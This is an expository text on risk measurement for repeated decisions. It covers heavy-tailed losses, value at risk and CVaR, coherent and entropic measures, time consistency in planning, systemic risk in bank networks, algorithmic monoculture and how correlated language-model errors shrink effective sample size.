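Even someone who knows how often catastrophes happen may not know how bad they are on average. In many textbook models, the average of past losses soon comes close to the true mean. This can fail if the distribution has a heavy tail, so that very large losses are rare but still common enough to keep shifting the average.

A standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is

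P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

where a lower α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) million dollars, and the worst fraction f of losses contributes a share f^((α − 1)/α) of it.

If α is 3, the worst one in a thousand losses contribute only 1% of the mean. If α is 1.1, the true mean is $11 million, and the worst one in a thousand losses contribute 53% of it. The worst one in a million still contribute 28%. A person with records of a thousand losses has a 37% chance of never having seen one of the worst one in a thousand. If she hasn't, the average in her records will typically be about $5 million. More data would bring her average closer to the true mean, but very slowly.

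When α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite, like the mean payoff in the St. Petersburg game, and the average loss keeps growing as more losses occur. With an α of 0.5, ten times as many losses typically produce about a hundred times as much total harm. The policy is then much worse than its number of instances suggests, even though the losses only add up.

Multiplying expected harm by N also stops being useful, since one instance and a million instances both have infinite expected harm. Beckstead and Thomas mention a similar problem with gains. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd gamble always yields one unit more than the St. Petersburg game, so it is clearly better, but both have the same infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas also show that if utility has no upper limit, the St. Petersburg game counts as better than every prize it could yield.

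Actual losses are limited because there is only so much to lose, so their mean is finite. But the mean may depend heavily on the limit. With an α of 0.5, capping losses at $1 trillion gives a mean of about $2 billion, and capping them at $100 trillion gives about $20 billion. If no past loss has come close to either cap, past losses provide little evidence about which cap is right.

Ignoring the tail avoids this question but leaves out much of the harm. If α is 1.1, someone who applies Buffon's threshold to the size of a single loss ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 cases, which contribute 43% of the mean loss.

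## Risk measures applied to a whole policy

A risk measure is a function that gives a distribution of outcomes one number for how risky it is. Applying one to the total result of a policy is a possible replacement for scoring choices one at a time. Value at risk, one of the best-known risk measures, leaves out the worst losses by design. Some writers measure losses and others measure rewards. Below, unless stated otherwise, the number is an amount of money, and higher is better.

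### Value at risk and CVaR

The 95% value at risk of an option is the highest amount z such that the chance of getting less than z is at most 5%. Suppose a lender makes a $1,000 loan, with a 96% chance of earning $50 in interest and a 4% chance of losing the whole $1,000. The chance of getting less than $50 is 4%, so the value at risk is a gain of $50. It would still be $50 if the possible loss were $1 million.

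If she makes two such independent loans, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. That is above 5%, so the value at risk of the pair is a loss of $950. A lender who checks each loan separately will never find a loss at the 95% level, even if she makes a hundred loans and has a 98% chance of at least one failure.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. For one loan, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% in which the loan fails and another 1% in which it doesn't, so the 5% CVaR is

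(0.04 × −1,000 + 0.01 × 50)/0.05 = −$790

| | One $1,000 loan | One $2,000 loan | Two independent $1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Chance of a loss | 4% | 4% | 7.84% |
| 95% value at risk | $50 | $100 | −$950 |
| 5% CVaR | −$790 | −$1,580 | −$984 |

A single large loan is less risky than two independent small ones when measured by value at risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives the opposite ranking, because the two small loans are unlikely to fail together.

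The measures differ most when losses have a heavy tail. For Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 million and an α of 1.1, the 95% value at risk is $15 million, but losses in the worst 5% of cases average $168 million.

### Coherent measures

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed axioms for what they called a coherent risk measure. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives a version for losses. The equivalent version for rewards is as follows.

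- Monotonicity: an option that pays at least as much as another in every case has at least as high a value.
- Cash additivity: adding a certain $10 to every outcome raises the value by $10.
- Convexity: putting half one's money into each of two options is worth at least the average of their separate values.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all the stakes by some factor multiplies the value by the same factor.

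CVaR satisfies all four. Value at risk fails convexity, because a portfolio of half of each of two independent loans has a value at risk of −$475, while either whole loan has a value at risk of $50.

The entropic measure fails homogeneity. Its formula is

−(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)]

This is the certain amount that someone with constant absolute risk aversion a considers as good as the gamble X. If a is 0.004 per dollar, one of Samuelson's tosses is worth $7.47, but a toss at double the stakes is worth −$48.42. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) accordingly describes the measure as convex but not positively homogeneous.

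However, a sensible risk measure may not need to be coherent, because most people have good reason to care about the size of the stakes. Someone who accepts the hundred tosses because a coherent measure gives them a positive value must also accept them at 10,000 times the stakes, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing $1 million or more.

### Measuring the total or each step

A planner facing a series of gambles can apply CVaR to the total at the end (static CVaR) or afresh at every step (nested CVaR). Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that nested CVaR needn't correspond to the lower tail of the total.

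For a hundred of Samuelson's tosses, the difference is enormous. The total has a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. In a bell curve, the worst 5% of cases lie on average 2.063 standard deviations below the mean, so the 5% CVaR of the total is about

5,000 − 2.063 × 1,500 ≈ $1,900

To apply the measure at every step, the planner starts with the last toss. That toss loses $100 half the time, so the worst 5% of cases are all losses, and the toss is worth −$100. The toss before it then leads to either $100 (200 − 100) or −$200 (−100 − 100), and the worst 5% of cases are all −$200. Each earlier toss lowers the value by another $100, so the hundred tosses are worth −$10,000, the worst result possible.

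| Tosses | 95% value at risk of the total | 5% CVaR of the total | 5% CVaR at every step | Entropic measure, a = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 | $7 |
| 10 | −$400 | −$470 | −$1,000 | $75 |
| 100 | $2,600 | $1,900 | −$10,000 | $747 |
| 1,000 | $42,200 | $40,200 | −$100,000 | $7,466 |

The nested result hardly depends on the odds. If each toss had a 94% chance of winning $200, a hundred tosses would still be worth −$10,000 by nested CVaR, because with a 6% chance of loss, the worst 5% of outcomes on each toss are all losses. The 5% CVaR of the total would be more than $16,000. Nested CVaR is therefore a poor way to express moderate caution about a long policy.

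CVaR of the total, however, gives the same answers as Samuelson's colleague. A planner who uses it refuses one or two tosses and accepts a hundred, whatever her wealth. This is because CVaR is in effect Buchak's formula with utility linear in money and a function r that stays at zero until the probability passes 95%.

### Why a planner may abandon the plan

CVaR of the total also shares a weakness of Buchak's rule. Suppose the planner has made no commitment and, after each toss, uses CVaR to compare playing all the remaining tosses with stopping. The 5% CVaR of the remaining tosses is positive when at least 38 remain and negative when fewer do, so she stops after 63 tosses. Her winnings so far make no difference because, by cash additivity, they add the same amount to the value of both options. She therefore ends up playing only 63 tosses, a plan that was worth about $700 to her on the first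 day, when the full hundred was worth $1,900.

A risk measure is time consistent if an option that will rank at least as high as another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, also ranks at least as high today. This condition is close to Event-Wise Dominance, the principle Stefánsson identified in the argument against the colleague. Static CVaR is not time consistent. The planner will not want the hundredth toss however the first 99 turn out, but on the first day she prefers 100 tosses to 99.

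A smaller example shows the cause. A taxi driver wants to maximize the 50% CVaR of her total takings over two days. On the first day she will earn either nothing or $300, with equal probability. On the second day she can take a fixed job for $100, or wait for passengers and earn either nothing or $250, again with equal probability.

Before the first day, the worst half of cases are those in which she earns nothing that day. Those cases would average $100 if she then took the fixed job and $125 if she waited for passengers, so her best plan is to wait after a bad first day. But if she has a bad first day and applies the 50% CVaR again the next morning, she values waiting at $0, because no passengers come in the worst half of the remaining cases. She values the fixed job at $100, so she drops her plan and takes the job.

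In the morning she considers only the worst half of the cases that were already the worst half. To carry out her original aim after a bad day, she would have to count all the remaining cases equally. She has only restarted the calculation from a new point, with the same circumstances and the same aversion to risk.

### Keeping a running total

Because of this inconsistency, ordinary dynamic programming can't find the plan with the best static CVaR. It scores each situation without regard to how the planner got there, and the driver's best act depends on what she has already earned. Muni and colleagues describe a solution published by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011. It uses another formula for the CVaR of the worst fraction f of cases:

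CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/f) × E[max(z − X, 0)] }

The shortfall, max(z − X, 0), is the amount by which the total X falls below a threshold z. For a fixed threshold, the planner only has to minimise the average shortfall, which dynamic programming can do.

1. Choose a threshold z.
2. Add the running total to the description of each situation, so that the planner knows how much more she needs to reach z.
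3. Work backward from the end, choosing the act with the smallest expected shortfall in each situation.
4. Calculate z minus the expected shortfall divided by f.
5. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the plan with the highest result.

For the driver, f is 0.5.

| Threshold | Shortfall after a bad day, fixed job | Shortfall after a bad day, waiting | Better act | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
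| $100 | $0 | $50 | fixed job | $100 |
| $200 | $100 | $100 | either | $100 |
| $250 | $150 | $125 | wait | $125 |
| $450 | $350 | $325 | wait | $75 |

At the $450 threshold, the calculation also includes a $50 shortfall after a good first day, when the driver takes the fixed job. The best value is $125, and the method finds the plan to wait. If she keeps the $250 threshold on the second morning, she won't change her mind, because waiting still has the smaller expected shortfall.

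The running total is easy to store for coin tosses, but in other problems it can take any value in a range, so each situation splits into infinitely many, one for each possible total. Work on other objectives uses the same method. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) applies it to value at risk, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies it to a wider class of measures of total cost. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to rewards that a program infers from people's feedback.

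Muni and colleagues identify two practical faults in the 2011 version. First, a program that learns by trial and error gets no signal until the end, when the shortfall becomes known. Second, repeated updating is guaranteed to reach the right values only from a restricted set of starting points. The only bounded function that the updating leaves unchanged is zero everywhere, which contains no information about what to do.

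Their remedy is to reward each step for how much it reduces the shortfall. With a threshold of $250, the driver starts $250 short. A $300 day immediately earns her the full 250 points, while a bad day earns none. If she waits after a bad day, she has an even chance of 250 points, which is better than the 100 points from the fixed job. Without discounting, the points add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the change doesn't affect which plan is best. Muni and colleagues prove that their updating converges from any bounded starting values, and they limit the size of the problem by rounding the running total to a grid.

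Programs that adjust a policy directly have a different difficulty, which *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) lists as "blindness to success". They estimate how to improve the policy only from runs in the lower tail, so at the 5% level they ignore about 95% of runs. If the bad runs all have the same result, the estimate can also be zero, in which case the program learns nothing. The paper proposes a method for problems where the only decision is when to stop, which doesn't need a running total because the planner receives a single reward.

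### Corrections to methods that track the risk level

Before the recent work on running totals, many researchers preferred to track the current risk level. The taxi driver begins by counting the worst 50% of cases. After a bad day she should count 100% of the cases that remain, and after a good day 0%. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, so a program can divide that range into a manageable number of steps. Chow and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind in 2015, and others built on it, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

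Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can fail however finely it divides the risk level. In their counterexample, a planner wants the highest 50% CVaR and is equally likely to face either of two situations. In the first, she can take 0 for certain or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, she gets 10 whatever she does.

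- If she plans to take the certain 0, the worst half of cases average 0.
- If she plans to gamble, the worst half includes the 20% of cases in which she loses 50, with the rest coming from those in which she gets 10. They average (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best possible value is therefore 0, but the algorithm reports 4. It searches for the least favourable way to divide the counted half of cases between the two situations, which gives the correct CVaR for a fixed plan. But it wrongly lets the planner choose a new act for each division. If all the counted cases are in the first situation, she gambles, for an average of 40. If 60% are there, the gamble and the certain 0 are both worth 0, and the overall value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No division gives less than 4 if she can choose a different act for each, but she has to choose one act, and no single act gives at least 4 under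 every division.

Hau and colleagues show that the method still works for evaluating a policy already chosen, and that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for value at risk. The errors don't affect the running-total methods. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the errors to inconsistent requirements on how the risk level should change from step to step. They also found a decision problem in which no single policy based on the risk level is best for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Muni and colleagues' algorithm covers all levels in one run, because it starts from a different threshold for each.

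These errors matter in practice because the value the algorithm returns can make a policy look safer than it is. They remained in the literature for eight years, in methods recommended for high-stakes uses.

### Why the entropic measure treats one gamble and many alike

The entropic measure avoids all these complications. Because of the logarithm in its formula, the value of several independent gambles together is the sum of their separate values. A hundred tosses are therefore worth accepting exactly when one is, as with exponential utility. A planner gets the same $747 whether she applies the measure once to the total or again at every step, and she has no reason to abandon her plan.

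Other measures also add up in this way. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) studied all measures that value a guaranteed amount at that amount, never rank an option below one with no better chance of reaching any given amount, and add up over independent gambles. They proved that every such measure is a weighted average of entropic measures with different coefficients, including the limiting cases of the mean and the worst and best outcomes. For example, an equal mixture of the mean and the worst outcome values one toss at 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25 and a hundred tosses at −$2,500.

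The result implies that employees of a firm who choose between gambles independently are sure to avoid dominated combinations only if they all use the same measure of this kind. Rabin and Weizsäcker found much the same for one person who considers each choice separately (narrow bracketing), and Mu and colleagues extend the condition to people who don't maximise expected utility.

Requiring time consistency as well leaves only the entropic family. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that a time-consistent measure must be entropic if it depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes and gives some weight to every possible loss. The mean and the worst outcome are again limiting cases, and the coefficient can be negative for someone who seeks risk. Their proof used infinitely many periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough. According to *Dynamic risk measures*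 (2010), the coefficient must also stay constant over time.

This case for the entropic measure is strong only if all its premises are convincing. Beiglböck and colleagues question the premise that only the final distribution matters, because it requires indifference to when news arrives. If the measure may also depend on the timing of information, other time-consistent measures become possible, including nested CVaR. Samuelson's bet illustrates the drawback. If the results are revealed one at a time, the nested CVaR value of a hundred tosses is −$10,000. If they are all revealed together at the end, the uncertainty is resolved in a single step and the value is $1,900. Someone who cares only about the final amount of money has no reason to accept this difference.

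If losses follow a Pareto distribution with no upper limit, the entropic measure is minus infinity for every positive a, however rare the losses are. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) considers measures that must remain finite for such heavy tails, provided the variance is finite. If these measures add up over independent gambles and never increase when a gamble is spread out around the same mean, they must equal the mean minus a constant times the variance. But this formula can give a negative value to a gamble that cannot lose money. With a constant of 0.002 per dollar, an even chance of $0 or $2,000 is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000.

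Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, also makes the entropic measure more complicated to use. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the planner must then use a different coefficient at each step, so the best rule changes over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead considers only rules that stay the same over time, and presents learning algorithms that converge to the best one.

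### Two measures tied to repeated play

Foster and Hart (2007), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, measure a gamble by how much wealth someone needs before it is safe to accept. Here a higher number means more risk. For a gamble X, the critical wealth R is the solution of

E[ln(1 + X/R)] = 0

For Samuelson's toss, this means (1 + 200/R)(1 − 100/R) = 1, so R is $200. Riedel and Hellmann (2013), in *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, use the same toss as an example but print R as $2,000, which doesn't satisfy their equation.

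Foster and Hart proved that a person is guaranteed to avoid bankruptcy, whatever series of gambles she is offered, if and only if she never accepts one whose R exceeds her current wealth. R is also the wealth at which someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the gamble. In the compounding coin game, Foster and Hart's rule limits the stake to half of one's wealth, the same limit that the typical growth rate gives.

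A person who follows the rule avoids bankruptcy but can still lose so much that she has to stop accepting the toss. If she has $200, she can accept it, but if she loses she has $100 and must refuse the next one. The chance that she will ever be stuck at $100 is 62%. Riedel and Hellmann also found that the equation has no solution for some simple gambles, such as one in which every result between −$100 and $200 is equally likely. In these cases they set R equal to the largest possible loss, which is $100 in this example, and prove that the rule still protects against bankruptcy.

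Aumann and Serrano (2008), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, use exponential utility instead. Their index is 1 divided by the absolute risk aversion at which a person is indifferent to the gamble. For Samuelson's toss, that risk aversion is 0.00481 per dollar, so the index is about $208. They derive the index from axioms, and the main one is roughly that less risk-averse people accept riskier gambles.

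| | One toss | One toss at double stakes | A hundred tosses, no stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster–Hart critical wealth | $200 | $400 | just over $10,000 |
| Aumann–Serrano index | $208 | $416 | $208 |

The two measures give similar values for a single toss but very different values for a policy of many tosses. Aumann and Serrano's index is the same for one toss and a hundred, as it must be with exponential utility. Foster and Hart's critical wealth always exceeds the largest possible loss of a gamble with finitely many outcomes, even if that loss has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Their measure works well for someone who can refuse each gamble as it comes, but for a long binding policy it is close to a worst-case measure.

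### Whether a utility function would do as well

One objection is that these measures are unnecessary, because someone who already scores the whole policy can choose a utility function that penalises bad totals heavily and maximise its expected value.

Several of the measures derive from expected utility. The entropic measure and Aumann and Serrano's index come from exponential utility, and Foster and Hart's measure comes from logarithmic utility. CVaR is also closely related to expected utility. Once the threshold is fixed, minimising the expected shortfall below it is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility function that rises linearly up to the threshold and is flat above it. The plan with the best CVaR for a given problem is therefore also the best plan under some utility function. Optimising value at risk similarly reduces to maximising the chance of reaching a target,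 then searching for the highest suitable target.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) handles these cases with one method. Its algorithm keeps a running total, finds the best plan for a utility function from every possible starting total, and then chooses the best starting total. It covers CVaR mixed with the mean, the entropic measure and mean minus variance, with any pattern of discounting over a known number of steps. Mixing in the mean fixes a defect in pure CVaR, which does not change when outcomes above the threshold improve. For example, after a good first day, the taxi driver could throw away $50 without lowering the 50% CVaR of her plan.

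The search for a threshold is the only step that a fixed utility function can't reproduce. The best threshold is $2,600 for a hundred tosses and −$400 for ten. Because the threshold moves, CVaR can reject one toss and accept a hundred at every level of wealth, which Samuelson's theorem rules out for a fixed utility function of final wealth. But the moving threshold also makes the planner abandon her plan. A utility function that gives each dollar lost since the start 2.5 times the weight of a dollar gained leads to the same two answers, and she can keep it until the end without inconsistency.

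The objection therefore holds for what an individual should do, but it is weaker for someone who has to set a limit for others. A regulator can require that the average loss in the worst 5% of years stay below a stated sum without knowing anyone's utility function, and an insurer can check whether it complies. Godbout and Durand call CVaR a gold standard in banking regulation, where a limit in money is more practical than a utility scale.

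Such a limit must still specify a period. If a trader plays ten tosses a week for ten weeks, the 5% CVaR is −$470 for each week and about $1,900 for the whole ten weeks. A rule that requires a positive CVaR therefore forbids all the tosses if it applies to each week, but permits them all if it applies to the ten-week total. The choice of period makes no difference under the entropic measure.

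## Instances that succeed or fail together

Taking Samuelson's bet a hundred times almost never loses money, but only because the tosses are independent. If the tosses tend to come out the same way, adding more of them does much less to reduce the risk of a loss.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for quantities that always move in step. Suppose each of N outcomes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances plus a term ρσ² for each outcome paired with each of the others:

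Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. It equals the variance for a smaller number of independent outcomes, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 100 and ρ = 0.1, N_eff is 100/10.9, or about 9.2, so a hundred instances carry the information of about nine independent ones. N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, however large N becomes.

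### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose all the colleague's tosses use one coin, and nobody knows exactly how often it wins. His beliefs about its chance of winning follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. If he knew that chance, the tosses would be independent. Because he doesn't, each win is evidence that the chance is higher, which raises the probability he assigns to winning the other tosses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the correlation between two tosses is the variance of the unknown chance divided by the variance of one toss, or 0.158²/0.25 = 0.1.

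Each toss still has a 50% chance of winning, so the mean total for a hundred tosses is still $5,000. The standard deviation of the total rises from $1,500 to 150 × √(100 × 10.9), or about $4,950. The chance of a net loss rises from 0.04% to about 16%.

| Tosses | Effective number | Chance of a net loss, independent | Chance of a net loss, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 17% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.04% | 16% |
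| 1,000 | 9.9 | almost 0% | 15% |

The last column levels off just below 15%, which is the chance that the coin wins less than a third of the time. With such a coin, more tosses only make a loss larger and more certain. The law of large numbers still holds, but the average settles at a value that depends on the coin, not at $50.

Single-choice evaluation misses all of this, because each toss has the same odds as before. This doesn't matter to someone who values every dollar equally. However, a person with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.004 per dollar accepts bundles of any size when the tosses are independent, but of at most three tosses with the unknown coin. Being able to stop partway would help her, because the early tosses are evidence about the coin. Her decision about one toss extended to many only because the tosses were independent. Samuelson's proof and Thoma's argument from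 the long run also assume independence.

### Where dependence comes from

A design flaw can be a shared cause, like the unknown coin. Suppose each of a hundred machines has a 1% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure and practically no chance that every machine fails. If instead the only risk is a flaw that all the machines share, there is a 1% chance that all hundred fail and a 99% chance that none do. Although the expected number of failures is one either way, the shared flaw matters to someone who can cope with a few failures but not a hundred.

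Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* describes small banks with similar holdings as "systemic as a herd". Even if one bank's trouble doesn't cause another's, whatever hurts one probably hurts them all.

In contagion, by contrast, one failure causes the next. A bank that can't repay its debts may leave its creditors unable to repay theirs. Rescuing the first bank can stop contagion but does nothing about a shared cause.

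Dependence can also arise when the payoff from a choice depends on how many others make it. Suppose a hundred funds each plan to sell a $100 asset if trouble comes, and each sale lowers the price by 50 cents. A fund that sells alone gets $100, but if they all sell, they average about $75. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider indirect effects like this more important than direct contracts between institutions. Wilkinson's similar agents differ because their choices are evidence about one another but don't change any gamble's payoff.

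### Four banks that look safe

Suppose four banks each owe $60 million to others in the group and have lent out the same amount. Each can lose its $10 million buffer and still pay everyone. A bank that loses more pays its depositors first and divides the rest among the banks it owes.

One bank now loses $25 million on its own business. If the banks lend in a ring, it owes all its debt to the next bank and pays $15 million too little. That bank uses up its buffer and pays the third bank $5 million too little, which the third bank can absorb, so two banks fail. If every bank instead owes $20 million to each of the others, the other three lose $5 million each and only the first bank fails.

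If the loss is $70 million, the bank pays the others nothing. When every bank lends to every other, each of the other three loses $20 million, twice its buffer. They then underpay one another, and all four fail. If the banks lend only within two separate pairs, only one pair fails.

| Pattern of lending | Failures after a $25 million loss | Failures after a $70 million loss | Depositors' losses in the $70 million case |
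|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 4 | $30 million |
| Every bank to every other | 1 | 4 | $30 million |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 | $50 million |

When every bank is linked to every other, a loss of up to $40 million, the sum of the four buffers, brings down one bank, and any larger loss brings down all four. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved that this pattern is general in their model. Dense links protect best against small shocks because they spread the loss over more buffers. Once a shock is too large for the buffers, the same links spread failure, and weakly connected groups do better because more of the loss falls on the failed banks' depositors and other senior creditors. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) reports that Gai and Kapadia found a similar pattern in 2010 and called such networks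 "robust-yet-fragile".

Suppose each bank has an independent 1% chance a year of losing $70 million, and a regulator accepts any bank with at most a 2% chance of failing. All four banks pass if the regulator assesses each one separately. But if every bank lends to every other, one such loss makes them all fail, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the banks lend only within two separate pairs, each bank's chance of failing stays just under 2%, and the chance that all four fail is about 0.04%.

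### Scoring a network

A regulator who wants to catch this must score the network instead of its members. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, start from a table that lists each firm's loss in each possible scenario. They prove that every measure satisfying their axioms has two parts:

risk = ρ₀(Λ(losses in scenario 1), …, Λ(losses in scenario n))

The aggregation function Λ turns the firms' losses in one scenario into a single number. An ordinary risk measure ρ₀, such as CVaR, then turns the numbers for all the scenarios into one score.

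Most of the axioms resemble those for coherent measures. The main addition is preference consistency. If a regulator prefers one network's losses to another's in every scenario, judging each scenario as if it were certain, she can't rate the first network as riskier overall.

The simplest aggregation function adds up all profits and losses. Chen and colleagues point out that this lets one firm's profit cancel another's loss, even though a regulator usually can't take money from the first to save the second. Counting only the losses avoids this problem.

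Another of their functions allows for contagion. It finds the cheapest mix of unpaid debts between banks and rescue money from the regulator, counting each dollar of rescue money as more than one dollar. With a weight of 1.5, the $70 million loss scores $75 million if every bank lends to every other and $85 million in the other two patterns. The first pattern scores best because every bank's buffer absorbs some of the loss, so the rescue takes $30 million instead of $50 million. A function that counts failed banks ranks the separate pairs best, so the choice of aggregation function can change which network counts as safer.

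*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) objects that aggregating before adding capital measures the cost of a bailout, not the capital that would prevent a crisis. In the example of the separate pairs, $50 million is enough to save the partner bank after the loss. To protect it beforehand, the regulator would have to put $50 million into each pair, because she doesn't know where the loss will fall. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) therefore includes measures that allocate capital to individual institutions before aggregating.

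CoVaR works from market data instead of a model of debts. It is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular institution is in a given state, measured as a loss. ΔCoVaR is the difference between its value when the institution is in distress and its value when the institution is having a typical week. If losses follow bell curves, then

ΔCoVaR = z × ρ × σ

where z is 2.33 at the 99% level, ρ is the correlation between the institution and the system, and σ is the system's standard deviation. If σ is 2%, an institution with a correlation of 0.8 has a ΔCoVaR of 3.7%, and one with a correlation of 0.1 has a ΔCoVaR of 0.5%. How risky the institution is on its own makes no difference. Splitting a large bank into identical small ones doesn't lower the figure for any of them, so a herd can't pass as a set of harmless small banks.

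Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR for 1,823 American financial firms from share prices between 1971 and 2013. They report that a forward-looking version, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of realised ΔCoVaR in the 2007–09 crisis. But the measure can't separate contagion from a shared cause, and they advise regulators not to use it as an explicit target.

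### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, its mistakes affect all of them. The usual worry about this "algorithmic monoculture" is that one unexpected shock could make them all fail, as a single disease can destroy a farm that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when there is no such shock and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

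In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its own ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for human evaluators, who put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 0.46 for an algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

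| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Yet both do worse when both use it than when neither does, and the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time instead of 11.6%. When both use it, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent evaluator would have assessed the candidates separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the independent evaluators and has this effect.

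The loss in the example is very small, and later work suggests that this may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to share an algorithm. A shared algorithm can also combine many independent estimates, though the benefit depends on how many are available. In the paper's comparisons, a combined algorithm did best, with diverse algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back.

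### How often language models make the same errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models provide independent estimates. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

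On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this.

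They also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, although some of these may have been poor candidates. However, in a simulated market where each person could take only one job, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

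Several studies report correlations, which give effective sample sizes directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on rough numerical estimates, so thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

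Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In the same study, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions, so thirty answers were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Yet for any one question, the random variation in repeated answers was practically independent. The model resembles the unknown coin in that it has a separate bias on each question, and collecting more answers doesn't remove that bias.

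*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so using models from different companies added little independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 leading models.

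| Study | Error correlation between different models | Independent models that 15 would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The tasks and definitions of error differ, so the ranking of the rows means little. By all four figures, 15 models are equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

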